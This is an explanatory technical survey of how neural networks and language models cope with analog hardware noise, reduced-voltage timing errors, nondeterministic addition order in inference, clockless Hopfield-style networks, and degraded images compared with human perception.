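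Correlated noise is harder to handle. Some arrays subtract a reference current from every column, and an inaccurate reference gives all columns the same error. Reversing a rotation that covers 256 columns can gather these errors into a single output, making the error there √256 = 16 times as large. In one of Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, an image network with such a rotation scored 82.7% when the reference aged along with the weights and 0.0% when it stayed fixed. With a different pattern of signs in the rotation, which leaves a shared error evenly spread, the network scored 82.7% even with the fixed reference. The method works here because its designers knew about the shared error and chose a rotation to suit it.

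### Writing word by word or refining a whole text

A diffusion language model starts with a text full of blanks and fills them in over many steps, whereas most language models write one token at a time and can't revise tokens they have already written. It first fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence and leaves uncertain ones until more of the surrounding text is in place.

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the two types on a cluster of 16 analog chips. The noise setting was 0.15, meaning that a weight's error has a standard deviation of about 15% of the weight's value. Lower loss and higher accuracy are better.

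| Model | Measure | Digital | On the chips | Highest noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, 45 million weights | Loss | 3.412 | 3.451 | 0.19 |
| Diffusion, 45 million | Loss | 3.465 | 3.494 | 0.27 |
| Word by word, 125 million | Loss | 3.183 | 3.207 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, 125 million | Loss | 3.236 | 3.242 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | School math | 74.8% | 51.2% | 0.03 |
| LLaDA (diffusion), 8 billion | School math | 70.2% | 62.8% | 0.09 |

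The last column shows that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise before their performance worsened by more than 2%, a limit Feng and colleagues call provisional. For Llama-3, a 2% drop is only about 20 of the 1,319 math questions, so the threefold difference is a rough estimate. Diffusion models also did better in simulations with two larger models of each type, scoring 20 to 45 percentage points higher on all eight tests at a noise setting of 0.3.

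Feng and colleagues tested whether the many steps average out the noise. On a real chip, programming errors stay the same at every step, so averaging would do little to reduce them. When the researchers drew new noise at each step, the models did not do consistently better, so averaging can't explain the advantage.

Their explanation is that diffusion models can delay uncertain choices. To test it, they made the models fix a token either at the start or eight steps later, with the same prompt and the same noise. Waiting reduced later mismatches from 83.5% to 26.5% in the smaller model and from 85% to 30% in the larger one. They also gradually revealed more of the correct text and measured how much higher the models scored the correct token than its closest alternative. The extra context increased this gap by much more than noise reduced it.

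These tests support the explanation, but it can't account for all the results. The small models form matched pairs, but the experimenters compared them by loss. A word-by-word model's loss is normally calculated with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so a wrong token can't affect later ones. Something other than delayed choices probably made the small diffusion models more tolerant. The models with eight billion weights had to write out answers, but they are not a matched pair, because Llama-3 had trained on 6.5 times as much text and its prompts contained eight worked examples instead of five.

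A diffusion model's tolerance of noise also depends on how many steps it runs. Noise lowered LLaDA's math score from 38.1% to 22.7% with 64 steps, but only from 74.1% to 71.2% with 512. The 512-step run took 5.6 seconds instead of 0.7 and used nearly eight times as much energy.

### What stays digital

None of these studies ran a complete language model on analog hardware. Büchel and colleagues used simulations, as did Karfakis and Gupta. Feng and colleagues used analog chips, but only for the matrix products with stored weights, which make up most of the computation. Digital processors did the rest, including the comparison of queries with keys, which gains nothing from an array of fixed weights because queries and keys change with every input. Karfakis and Gupta also kept the model's input and output layers digital, and Büchel and colleagues kept the stored keys and values of earlier tokens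 in 16-bit digital form.

Karfakis and Gupta found that in one layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, the token that opens every prompt produced an activation of 17,616, compared with at most 9 for the other tokens they examined. A converter with a range wide enough for this value would round the others very coarsely. Because the token is always the same, Karfakis and Gupta computed its effects digitally in advance, which lowered perplexity under noise from about 230 to 22.

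Digital parts can also adapt a model after engineers have programmed the arrays. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, leave the analog weights fixed and train small additional modules for each task. Feng and colleagues' system must also handle outright defects, so it moves weights from defective columns to spare ones.

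Making language models tolerate noise on analog chips takes extra computation, though sometimes only a little. Karfakis and Gupta's changes add less than 1% to the number of operations, while noise-aware training takes thousands of processor-hours and diffusion models need more steps to become more tolerant. These methods also don't restore the exact result, as error-correcting memory does for a flipped bit, because a slightly wrong analog weight can't be distinguished from a correct one.

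Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much energy it saves. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analog hardware could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 processor for models that fit on the chip. In Büchel and colleagues' simulation of Phi-3-mini, analog hardware was only 3.6 times as energy-efficient as an idealized graphics processor that is never idle. At that ratio, the saving would disappear if overcoming the noise took four times as many steps.

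## Arithmetic that finishes late or runs in a different order

Analog chips give up exact arithmetic to save energy, and digital chips can make a similar trade by running at a lower voltage. *FATE* (Zhang and Garg, 2018) explains that the power a circuit uses for switching falls with the square of the voltage, so a 10% lower voltage saves about 19% of that power. But a lower voltage also slows the circuit, so some results may arrive too late.

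### Why a late signal gives a wrong value

A clock coordinates the parts of a digital chip. At every tick, storage cells record the outputs of the circuits that feed them, and the circuits start on their next inputs. An output takes time to settle because signals pass through many gates one after another. If the clock ticks before the output settles, the cell records whatever value the output has at that moment, which may be wrong. The circuit is intact and would give the right result with slightly more time.

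These errors are often large because the high-order bits tend to settle last. To add 1 to 127, or 01111111 in binary, a simple adder carries a 1 from the lowest bit to the highest, one position at a time. The correct sum is 10000000, or 128. If the clock ticks just before the carry reaches the top bit, the cell records 00000000, or 0.

Engineers normally prevent timing errors by setting the voltage high enough for the slowest possible calculation under bad conditions. The slowest calculations are rare, so this margin usually wastes energy. In 2003, Ernst and colleagues introduced a circuit called Razor to save some of that energy. Razor records each output twice, once at the clock tick and once slightly later. If the two values differ, the first was recorded too early, and the chip repeats the calculation with a slower clock.

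Repeating late calculations works poorly on large chips for neural networks. The core of Google's TPU, for example, is a grid of 65,536 units. Each multiplies a weight by an activation, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum to the next unit. The units work in lockstep, so if one repeats its work, all the others wait. Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues (2018), in *ThUnderVolt*, calculated that if each unit is late once in 100,000 clock ticks, at least one unit is late in about half of all ticks. Below 90% of the normal voltage, the repeated work uses more energy than the lower voltage saves.

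An option with less overhead is to ignore the errors and rely on the network's tolerance, but this works badly too. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a network for handwritten digits at 85% of the normal voltage, only one step in 10,000 was late, yet the typical error in one layer's activations was 34 times the average correct activation. Accuracy falls sharply once about one step in a thousand is late. At that rate, about 23% of sums with 256 terms contain an error.

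### Leaving out a product

ThUnderVolt also detects late signals but doesn't repeat the work. A late unit uses the next clock cycle to finish its step correctly, and the unit after it passes on the result without adding its own product. Suppose four units should add the products 3, −1, 2 and 1 to get 5. If the second unit is late, the third leaves out its 2, and the result is 3. The error equals the missing product, which is usually small because most weights in a trained network are small. This fits El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's proofs, in which a missing value does much less harm than an arbitrary one.

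Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chip modeled on the TPU, at voltages down to 65% of normal. At the lowest voltage, some layers had up to 20 times as many late steps as others, so the method sets a separate voltage for each layer. The method saved 36% of the energy for photograph recognition, 50% for speech recognition, and 56% for both handwritten digit recognition and news topic classification. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, even when more than 10% of steps were late. An ideal version of detecting late steps and repeating them saved at most 20% of the energy.

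The savings apply only to the grid of units, which uses roughly 80% of the chip's power. The photograph results are also less direct than the others. Zhang and Garg estimated that a full timing simulation of that network would take 384 hours for 256 pictures, so they simulated 32 of the grid's 256 columns and inserted errors into the rest at the same rate.

The way a chip writes negative numbers also affects how much energy it can save. In the usual format, 0 is 00000000 and −1 is 11111111, so a running sum that goes from 0 to −1 changes every bit. Zhang and Garg found that storing the sign separately saved 18% more energy at the same accuracy, probably because it avoids many of these changes.

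### Language models at reduced voltage

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied language models on a simulated chip that normally runs at 0.9 volts. They estimated how often results would be wrong at lower voltages, then flipped high-order bits in matrix products at those rates.

The models tolerated errors fairly well in the calculation of queries, keys and values. They were much more sensitive to errors in the output layer of the attention block and in the layer that shrinks each token's list of activations at the end of the feed-forward block. Both layers feed into a normalization step. In one example, a single error raised the standard deviation of the activations from 2.83 to 6.30, so normalization reduced the other activations to less than half their proper size. This may also help explain why the shrinking layer was a weak point in the earlier bit-flip experiments. Errors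 elsewhere are more limited in size. For instance, the chip converts keys back to 8-bit numbers, which limits how large a wrong key can be.

For the same total error, the tolerant parts coped with a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors badly reduced accuracy. Xie and colleagues therefore put a checksum on each matrix product but ignored small mismatches. The chip repeats a product at normal voltage only if it contains enough large errors to matter. The extra circuits increase the chip's area by 1.4% and its power use by 1.8%.

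One test lowered the voltage to 0.72 volts for the calculation of keys in OPT-1.3B, a Meta model with 1.3 billion weights. Perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The chip used 23% less energy than with the best earlier protection method. Across two models, the savings were 10% to 36% for the tolerant parts and 2% to 3% for the sensitive ones. These figures are for one type of operation at a time, so the small losses in accuracy might add up if every operation ran at reduced voltage.

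Both studies needed circuits that detect errors, as well as the network's tolerance, to get their savings. The tolerance reduced how much work the chip had to repeat.

### When the order of addition changes

Even if every signal arrives on time, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In bfloat16 (BF16), the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Ordinary programs that round after each addition have the same problem, while programs that add whole numbers exactly do not.

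Hardware often reduces the problem by adding in 32-bit precision and rounding to BF16 only at the end. Both orders then give 258. But a tiny difference in the 32-bit sum can still change the final rounding, since 256.9999 becomes 256 and 257.0001 becomes 258. A language model rounds results in every layer, so this can happen at many points.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes the common explanation that a language model's outputs vary mainly because parallel processor cores finish at unpredictable times and the chip adds their results as they arrive. The company's researchers repeated the same matrix product 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits every time.

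They found that the order depends mainly on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the work according to the number of requests in the batch, regardless of their content. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor with two cores that has to add four numbers for each request. With one request, the software splits the sum between the cores and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four, each core can handle whole requests, so it adds a, b, c and d from left to right.

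The type of processor matters too, because different generations round differently inside their matrix units. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models in BF16 on three types of Nvidia processor. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, at least two of the processors produced different texts. The researchers first had to rule out a simpler cause, the date in one model's prompt, which alone made up to 37.6% of the results differ in tests that ran over two days.

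### From a rounding difference to a different text

Software that always picks the most probable token can give different answers to the same question, even though it makes no random choices, because a rounding difference can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, report one run that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs therefore produced different words, and the rest of each answer depended on that word.

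Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared a model's answers to requests run alone with its answers to the same requests on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens were often identical, but after the first difference, most pairs soon matched at almost no positions.

Cooper and colleagues measured how common near ties are. They defined the gap between the two most likely tokens as the difference in the natural logarithms of their probabilities, so a gap of 0.1 means the first token is about 10.5% more likely than the second. About 1% of tokens had a gap smaller than 0.1. Changing the type of processor typically changed the gap by 0.063. If about 0.6% of tokens have a gap smaller than 0.063, and half of the changes narrow the gap, about 0.3% of choices flip. At that rate, the chance that an answer of 1,000 tokens contains no flip is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

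Models that reason at length are therefore especially likely to give different answers. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of processor, two or four processors at a time, and three batch sizes. The software always picked the most probable token. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, they report that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Both figures are standard deviations, so the best and worst configurations were further apart. With 32-bit arithmetic, the same model's accuracy and answer lengths did not vary on this test.

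### A different answer or a worse one

The 9% variation does not show that some configurations made the model worse at math. On a 30-problem test, each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each problem would have scores with a standard deviation of 9.1 points by luck alone. On a 500-problem test, the actual model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

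Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem. The standard deviation across configurations was then below 1 point for all four models. Rounding order seems to affect which problems a model solves in a particular run much more than how many it solves on average.

Different texts can also be equally correct. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true because Queens is part of New York City. A timing error in a high-order bit, by contrast, moves a result far from the correct value, and enough of these errors lower the model's average accuracy.

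Small differences can still do harm if a system relies on exact agreement. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, one program often generates the answers and another updates the weights. Many methods assume that both programs compute the same probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, rounding differences between the two programs made training collapse partway through. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for the differences or eliminated them.

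### What a fixed order costs

Software can make answers repeatable by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size, but then it can't use the fastest method for each size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a popular program for running language models, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The table compares it with other methods.

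| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed order (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42 seconds for 1,000 answers instead of 26 |
| Fixed order in SGLang (LMSYS) | 34% more time on average |
| Fixed batch size (Zhao and colleagues) | 32.6 milliseconds per step instead of 19.4 |
| Check and roll back (Gond and colleagues) | 911 tokens per second instead of 931, with one request in 11 needing a repeatable answer |
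| 32-bit arithmetic (Yuan and colleagues) | About twice the memory and time |

Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and, while the model writes, keep the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests. A fixed order took 88.4 milliseconds per step in the same test. Gond and colleagues detect and repeat in software. The model writes at full speed, then recalculates a short stretch of tokens in a fixed order and discards everything after the first mismatch. This check is fast because the model can process existing tokens all at once. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the model had to rewrite at most 11% of its tokens. In SGLang's fixed-order mode, by contrast, a single request needing a repeatable answer in a batch of 11 slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second.

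Better programming may remove much of the slowdown caused by doing arithmetic in a fixed order. LMSYS attributes most of its slowdown to code that nobody has optimized yet, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for the fixed-order software that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built to train and run its models.

Repeatability is harder across different types of processor. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, up to 0.51% of problems still produced different texts with 32-bit arithmetic alone. Their method combines 32-bit arithmetic with a fixed order of addition and avoids the processors' matrix units. It produced identical matrix products on all three types of processor and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier 32-bit method. One math problem still came out differently because the method does not fix the order of addition in the attention calculation.

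Existing fixed-order modes also don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, by comparing the models' scores bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, one version of vLLM's mode gave matching scores in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of 90 when the software split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. Such mismatches need not change the text, since most tokens are not nearly tied. Qin and colleagues also built their own system with a computer-checked proof of repeatability, and its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They note that the proof does not cover correctness, so a system could meet their definition and still give the same wrong answer every time.

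## Networks without a common clock

In a clocked chip, a signal that misses a clock tick can cause an error. Brains seem to work without a common clock. Hopfield (1982) wrote in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* that there was no evidence of global synchrony among neurons, and that nerve signals travel too slowly for a brain to make good use of it. He therefore designed a model of memory in which each unit updates at its own random times.

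### Recalling a pattern from part of it

A Hopfield network stores patterns and recovers a whole pattern from an incomplete or damaged one. Each unit connects to every other unit, and in the most common version each unit's value is either +1 or −1. To update a unit, the network takes the weighted sum of the other units' values and sets the unit to the sign of that sum. If the sum is zero, the unit keeps its value.

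Storing a pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if their values in the pattern match and subtracts 1 if they differ. Suppose a network of five units has stored one pattern and starts with one unit wrong. The other four units push the wrong unit toward its correct value with a combined strength of 4. Each correct unit gets three pushes toward its present value and one away from it, so it doesn't change. The network therefore corrects the error whichever unit updates first.

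To show that such a network always settles, Hopfield defined its energy as

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where sᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection to unit i from unit j, and the sum covers all i and j that differ. If h is the weighted sum that arrives at unit i, the part of the energy that depends on this unit is −sᵢh. An update gives sᵢ the same sign as h, which makes this part −|h|, the lowest it can be. If the unit changes, the energy falls by 2|h|, or stays the same if it doesn't change. The network has a finite number of states and can't return to one with higher energy, so it eventually stops changing. Nothing in the argument depends on which unit updates next.

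The proof requires symmetric weights (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ). If the two weights differ, the energy depends on their average while the unit responds only to the incoming one, so an update can raise the energy. The proof also assumes that no unit connects to itself. A unit with a self-connection of −1 and no other input would flip at every update.

The units must also update one at a time. Take two units with a connection of +1 that start at (+1, −1). If a common clock makes both update together, each takes the other's old value, so the state alternates between (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) and never settles. If they update one at a time, the network settles at (−1, −1) when the first unit goes first and at (+1, +1) when the second does.

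The example also shows that the update order can decide where the network settles. This matters most for ambiguous cues such as (+1, −1), which is exactly halfway between the two stable states. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, the network settled on the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when at most five of the cue's units were wrong, but only about 20% of the time when 12 were wrong.

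The patterns share the same weights, so they interfere with one another. Hopfield found that a network can store about 0.15 patterns per unit before recall becomes unreliable. A network of 100 units almost always recalled five patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half were recalled with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest changed into something quite different. Symmetric connections guarantee that the network settles, but they aren't always necessary. With one direction of each connection removed, the network still settled, though it made errors more often.

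### When every order gives the same answer

Some computations reach the same result whatever order their steps run in, even if they use out-of-date values. Suppose one unit repeatedly sets x to y/2 + 1 and another sets y to x/2 + 1. Only x = y = 2 stays fixed under these updates. If y is too high by 0.8, the new x is too high by only 0.4, whether that y is new or several steps old.

Suppose every unit updates at least once every s steps and uses values that are at most τ steps old. After s steps, every unit has a new value whose error is at most half the largest earlier error. After another τ steps, no unit still uses the older values. The largest error therefore falls by at least half every s + τ steps, whatever order the units update in.

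This guarantee requires that each update shrink the largest difference from the answer and that the delays have an upper limit. Without a limit, a very old value could bring back an old error at any time. Training with late gradients does not meet the first condition, so it needed smaller steps when delays were longer.

*Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) introduces a network that meets the first condition. It works on a graph, where each node repeatedly updates its numbers from those of its neighbors. In one test, the network had to sort 1,500 nodes into three communities. Every node updated at least once every five steps and used values from its neighbors that were up to two steps old. Over 20 random schedules, the network's output scores typically differed by 0.07% from those it produced with simultaneous updates. The difference was 4.1% when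 the researchers removed the step that guarantees the shrinking, and 7.1% for a different network without that guarantee.

The experiment used one trained copy of each network on one graph, and the scores can change without any node moving to another community. Still, the gap between 0.07% and 4.1% is large and fits the theory.

The guarantee limits what a network can do, because if every update shrinks differences, the network ends in the same state wherever it starts. A Hopfield network can't work this way, because its final state has to depend on the cue it starts from. The guarantee also applies outside neural networks. The example with x and y could be a few lines of ordinary software, and it would tolerate delays equally well.

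Theilman and Aimone (2026), in *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm*, studied a network that solves equations from physics by settling into a solution. Its spiking neurons accumulate input until it passes a threshold, send out a brief pulse and start again. A group of neurons represents each unknown number, and if some neurons in the group fail, the others fire more often to compensate. With 16 neurons per group, the network could lose up to 32% of its neurons before its accuracy fell significantly.

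It also kept working when Theilman and Aimone deleted 90% of the pulses, though they count the loss of accuracy as negligible if the error grows less than tenfold. They contrast this with earlier work in which a single bit flip could derail a conventional equation solver. They did not delay pulses, so the results are only indirect evidence about timing.

### Why sequences fall apart

A network that recalls a tune or the steps of a task has to move from each pattern to the next instead of settling on one. One way to do this is to set the weight to unit i from unit j by multiplying unit i's value in the next pattern by unit j's value in the current one, then summing these products over all the patterns. These weights are asymmetric, so Hopfield's proof that a network settles doesn't apply.

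The method works when all units update simultaneously. If the network is in pattern A, every unit responds to A and switches to its value in B. At the next tick, they all switch to their values in C.

If the units instead update one at a time, each once per round, and the patterns are random and few, the first units respond to A and switch to B. Halfway through the round, half of the units are in B and half are still in A. The next unit therefore gets equally strong pushes toward B, from the units in A, and toward C, from the units in B. After that, the push toward C is usually stronger, so by the end of the round about half the units are in B and most of the others are in C. The next round starts from this mixture.

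Hopfield encountered this problem in 1982. He added asymmetric weights to the symmetric ones so that the network would stay near one pattern for a while and then move to the next. The network could not produce sequences longer than four patterns, and did not follow even those faithfully.

### A second population that supplies inertia

Gökmen, Fruchart and colleagues (2026), in *Inertial Asynchronous Computation*, solved the problem by adding a second population of neurons. Each neuron xᵢ in the first population has a partner pᵢ in the second, and they update by the rules

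xᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ + λpᵢ + noise)

pᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ xⱼ + noise).

The weights J and K are both divided by N, the number of neurons in a population. The J weights are the usual symmetric ones, and they hold the x neurons in a stored pattern. The K weights are asymmetric, and the p neurons use them to compute the next pattern. The parameter λ sets how strongly each p neuron pushes its partner toward that pattern.

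Gökmen and colleagues compare x to the position of a moving ball and p to its momentum. A ball rolling through honey stops in the first dip, while one with inertia can roll on. In the network, the dips correspond to mixtures of patterns. Mixtures still occur, but in the simulations, whenever either the x or the p neurons were in a mixture, the other population held a single pattern.

The network behaves in one of three ways, which the researchers call phases. If λ is small, it recalls one pattern and stays there, because the J weights hold each x neuron in place with a strength of about 1, which a weaker push can't overcome. If λ is large enough, the network goes through the sequence in order and then starts again. If it has stored too many patterns, it recalls none of them, a state the researchers call blackout.

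At large λ, the network can store a sequence of up to about 0.17N patterns, where N is the number of neurons in each of its two populations. With N = 256, that is about 43 patterns. The capacity per neuron is slightly above Hopfield's limit of 0.15 for static recall if only one population is counted, but only about 0.085 if both are. As the number of patterns increases, recall stays good up to a point and then fails abruptly.

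An older method keeps exact copies of the network's past states in a separate memory and feeds them back after a delay of about one full round of updates. In the new design, noisy neurons produce the delay.

### The test on a spiking chip

Neuromorphic chips contain circuits that imitate neurons and communicate by pulses, but they handle timing differently. Theilman and Aimone note that communication on IBM's TrueNorth and on SpiNNaker can be unpredictable, while Intel's Loihi can make all its cores wait for one another, which takes some extra computation.

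Gökmen and colleagues used a chip called DYNAP-SE, whose analog neurons run in continuous time. They put each population of 256 neurons on its own core and stored four patterns shaped like the digits 1 to 4. After a half-second input shaped like a 4, the chip went through the digits in order without further input, holding each one for about 200 milliseconds. When they weakened the second population's influence, the chip stayed on one pattern. Blackout began at about 0.17 patterns per neuron in a population, as in the simulations.

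Four digits are only about a tenth of that capacity, so the demonstration was easy. But the chip's timing was much less regular than that of the main simulations, where every neuron updated exactly once per round. Small differences between the analog circuits make their neurons fire irregularly.

In simulations with completely random timing, where each update goes to a randomly chosen neuron, the basic two-population network lost the sequence. After as many updates as there are neurons, about 37% of the neurons have not updated at all and 26% have updated more than once. Adding a refractory period, a short rest after each update during which a neuron cannot update again, restored the recall.

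Like biological neurons, the neurons on the chip have a refractory period, which on the chip lasted 7.7 milliseconds. When the experimenters slowed the connections' responses so much that this period was short by comparison, the digits blurred into one another. The network thus needs no common clock, but it does need a local mechanism that keeps some neurons from getting far ahead of others.

A later version of the model amplifies the strongest match between the network's state and the stored patterns. It recalled sequences even with completely random timing. It can also store patterns that resemble one another, such as the frames of a film. When the researchers gave it many noisy copies of each frame, it replayed clean frames it had never received. They tested this version only in simulations.

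### Other ways to supply the order

Inertia is not enough for every computation. Gökmen and colleagues also tested cellular automata, which are rows of cells with two possible values. At each step, all the cells update together, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbors. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

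With asynchronous updates, their network reproduced only 18 of the 256 rules exactly, all of them simple. Rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation, was among the failures. About half the cells were wrong, as many as random guessing would produce. A cell that updates early creates combinations of neighbors that would never occur if all cells changed together, and the rule then gives the wrong result.

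Giving each cell its own three-setting clock corrected this. A cell could advance only if neither neighbor was a step behind. With these clocks, the network reproduced rule 110 exactly under any order of updates.

Hitron and Parter (2019), in *Counting to Ten with Two Fingers*, give a general method for converting a spiking network that needs simultaneous steps into one whose connections have unequal delays. For a network with n neurons and a longest delay of L steps, the number of neurons in the converted network is at most proportional to n + L log L. The extra time can grow with the cube of L. The designer must know an upper limit on the delay, because neurons in this model can't store an early signal until a late one arrives.

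The order can also come from the input. *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues, 2022) describes a Hopfield-like network of 10,000 neurons that moves between stored patterns only when an input triggers the move. In an example with eight Greek gods, the input "overthrown by" moves the network to Kronos if it is at Uranus, and to Zeus if it is at Kronos. Each move has two stages that need separate inputs, so an input that lasts too long doesn't move the network two gods ahead.

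The network still followed the right route when each neuron had only a 10% chance of updating at each step, but the experimenters had to hold each input for 40 steps instead of 10. About 1.5% of the neurons would still not have updated during a given input, but the network could correct these as it would any damaged pattern. So the network doesn't need precise internal timing, as long as the inputs arrive in the right order and last long enough.

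### When the world keeps moving

A network that controls a robot has limited time to settle, because the robot's surroundings change while the network computes. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with simulated robots and simple video games. If each layer takes one time step, a three-layer network acts on an observation that is three steps old.

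A network can still act at every step if its layers work in parallel, each on a different observation. To reduce the delay itself, the researchers added shortcuts that carry new observations directly to later layers, so the network can react quickly to the latest observation while processing older ones further.

On four simulated robots, a network that computed its layers one after another had an average score estimated at 47% of that of a network with no delay. The estimate was 86% for a network with parallel layers and 91% for one with parallel layers and shortcuts. All three also received information about recent actions or observations. But at this speed, the shortcuts lowered the score on two of the four robots. On a set of simplified Atari games, the best network with shortcuts scored only about half as much as one without delay.

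These networks were slow but not asynchronous, because all their neurons started and finished each step together. As a first step toward asynchrony, Anokin and colleagues tried dropout, setting random activations to zero. They reasoned that a system could ignore any neuron that had gone too long without an update, much as El Mhamdi and Guerraoui count the slowest units as zero in their bounds. On one simulated robot, the score began to fall only when dropout exceeded about 40%.

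Dropout only approximates true asynchrony. A late neuron would normally keep sending its old value, which may be more misleading than the zero that dropout substitutes. The same slow neurons might also be late every time, whereas dropout picks new ones at random. The researchers also used dropout during training, so the network had learned to tolerate it.

A network can therefore do without a clock if it only has to reach a resting state, such as a stored pattern or the solution to a set of equations. If the intermediate steps matter, as in a sequence or a general program, something has to keep them in order, whether a second population, refractory periods, local clocks or well-timed inputs. Real-time control also requires timely answers, because a correct answer may no longer be right if it arrives too late. Biological neurons have refractory periods and connections of different speeds,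 so brains may keep sequences in order in a similar way, but the chip experiment can't show that they do.

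## Blurred, noisy and filtered images shown to people and networks

People and neural networks both make mistakes when their input is poor, even if the network's hardware is working correctly. Researchers can show both the same degraded images and test whether they make the same mistakes.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues degraded photographs of 16 kinds of things, such as chairs, airplanes and dogs. They did this in twelve ways, for example by removing the color, lowering the contrast, rotating the pictures or adding random noise. A low-pass filter blurred the pictures by removing fine detail, and a high-pass filter removed the coarse structure and left mostly edges. They applied many of the distortions at eight strengths.

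Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed immediately by a noise pattern to interrupt further processing in the brain. They then clicked on one of the 16 categories. This procedure was meant to make the comparison fair to networks that pass a picture through their layers only once. The experiments therefore tested what people recognize at a glance, and people might do better with more time. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and all the experiments together collected 82,880 answers.

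The three networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small sets of weights to every part of a picture. They had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 narrow categories. To get one of the 16 answers, the experimenters added up a network's probabilities for the narrow categories under each answer, such as all breeds of dog, and took the answer with the highest total.

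The networks did about as well as people on pictures with missing or altered colors. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur, high-pass filtering and rotation. The networks also made different errors from people. As the pictures got worse, people still used all 16 categories about equally often, while the networks' answers became concentrated in a few. With strong noise, one network answered "bottle" almost every time.

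Training on distorted pictures helped networks only with the distortion they were trained on. A network trained on one type of noise beat people on that type. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on noise that made every pixel slightly lighter or darker. The two types look much alike to people. Noise-aware training for analog chips generalized better, since Büchel and colleagues' model also tolerated types of noise not used in its training.

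### Texture or shape

A network may fail on degraded pictures because it relies on different features from people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Many answers, from both people and networks, matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

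The preference for texture seems to come from the training pictures. Texture alone is often enough to sort ImageNet photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of them. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the category. When they trained and tested the small-patch network on these pictures, the figure fell to 10%.

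A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also handled nearly every distortion except blur better than the ordinary ResNet-50. So the same design can learn to rely on either texture or shape. But a preference for shape doesn't guarantee human-like errors, because two observers who both use shape may still find different pictures hard.

### Which pictures each one misses

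The formula for error consistency, which counts two observers as agreeing on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two observers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 76%, their error consistency is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. A score of 1 means they miss exactly the same pictures, and a negative score means they agree less often than chance predicts.

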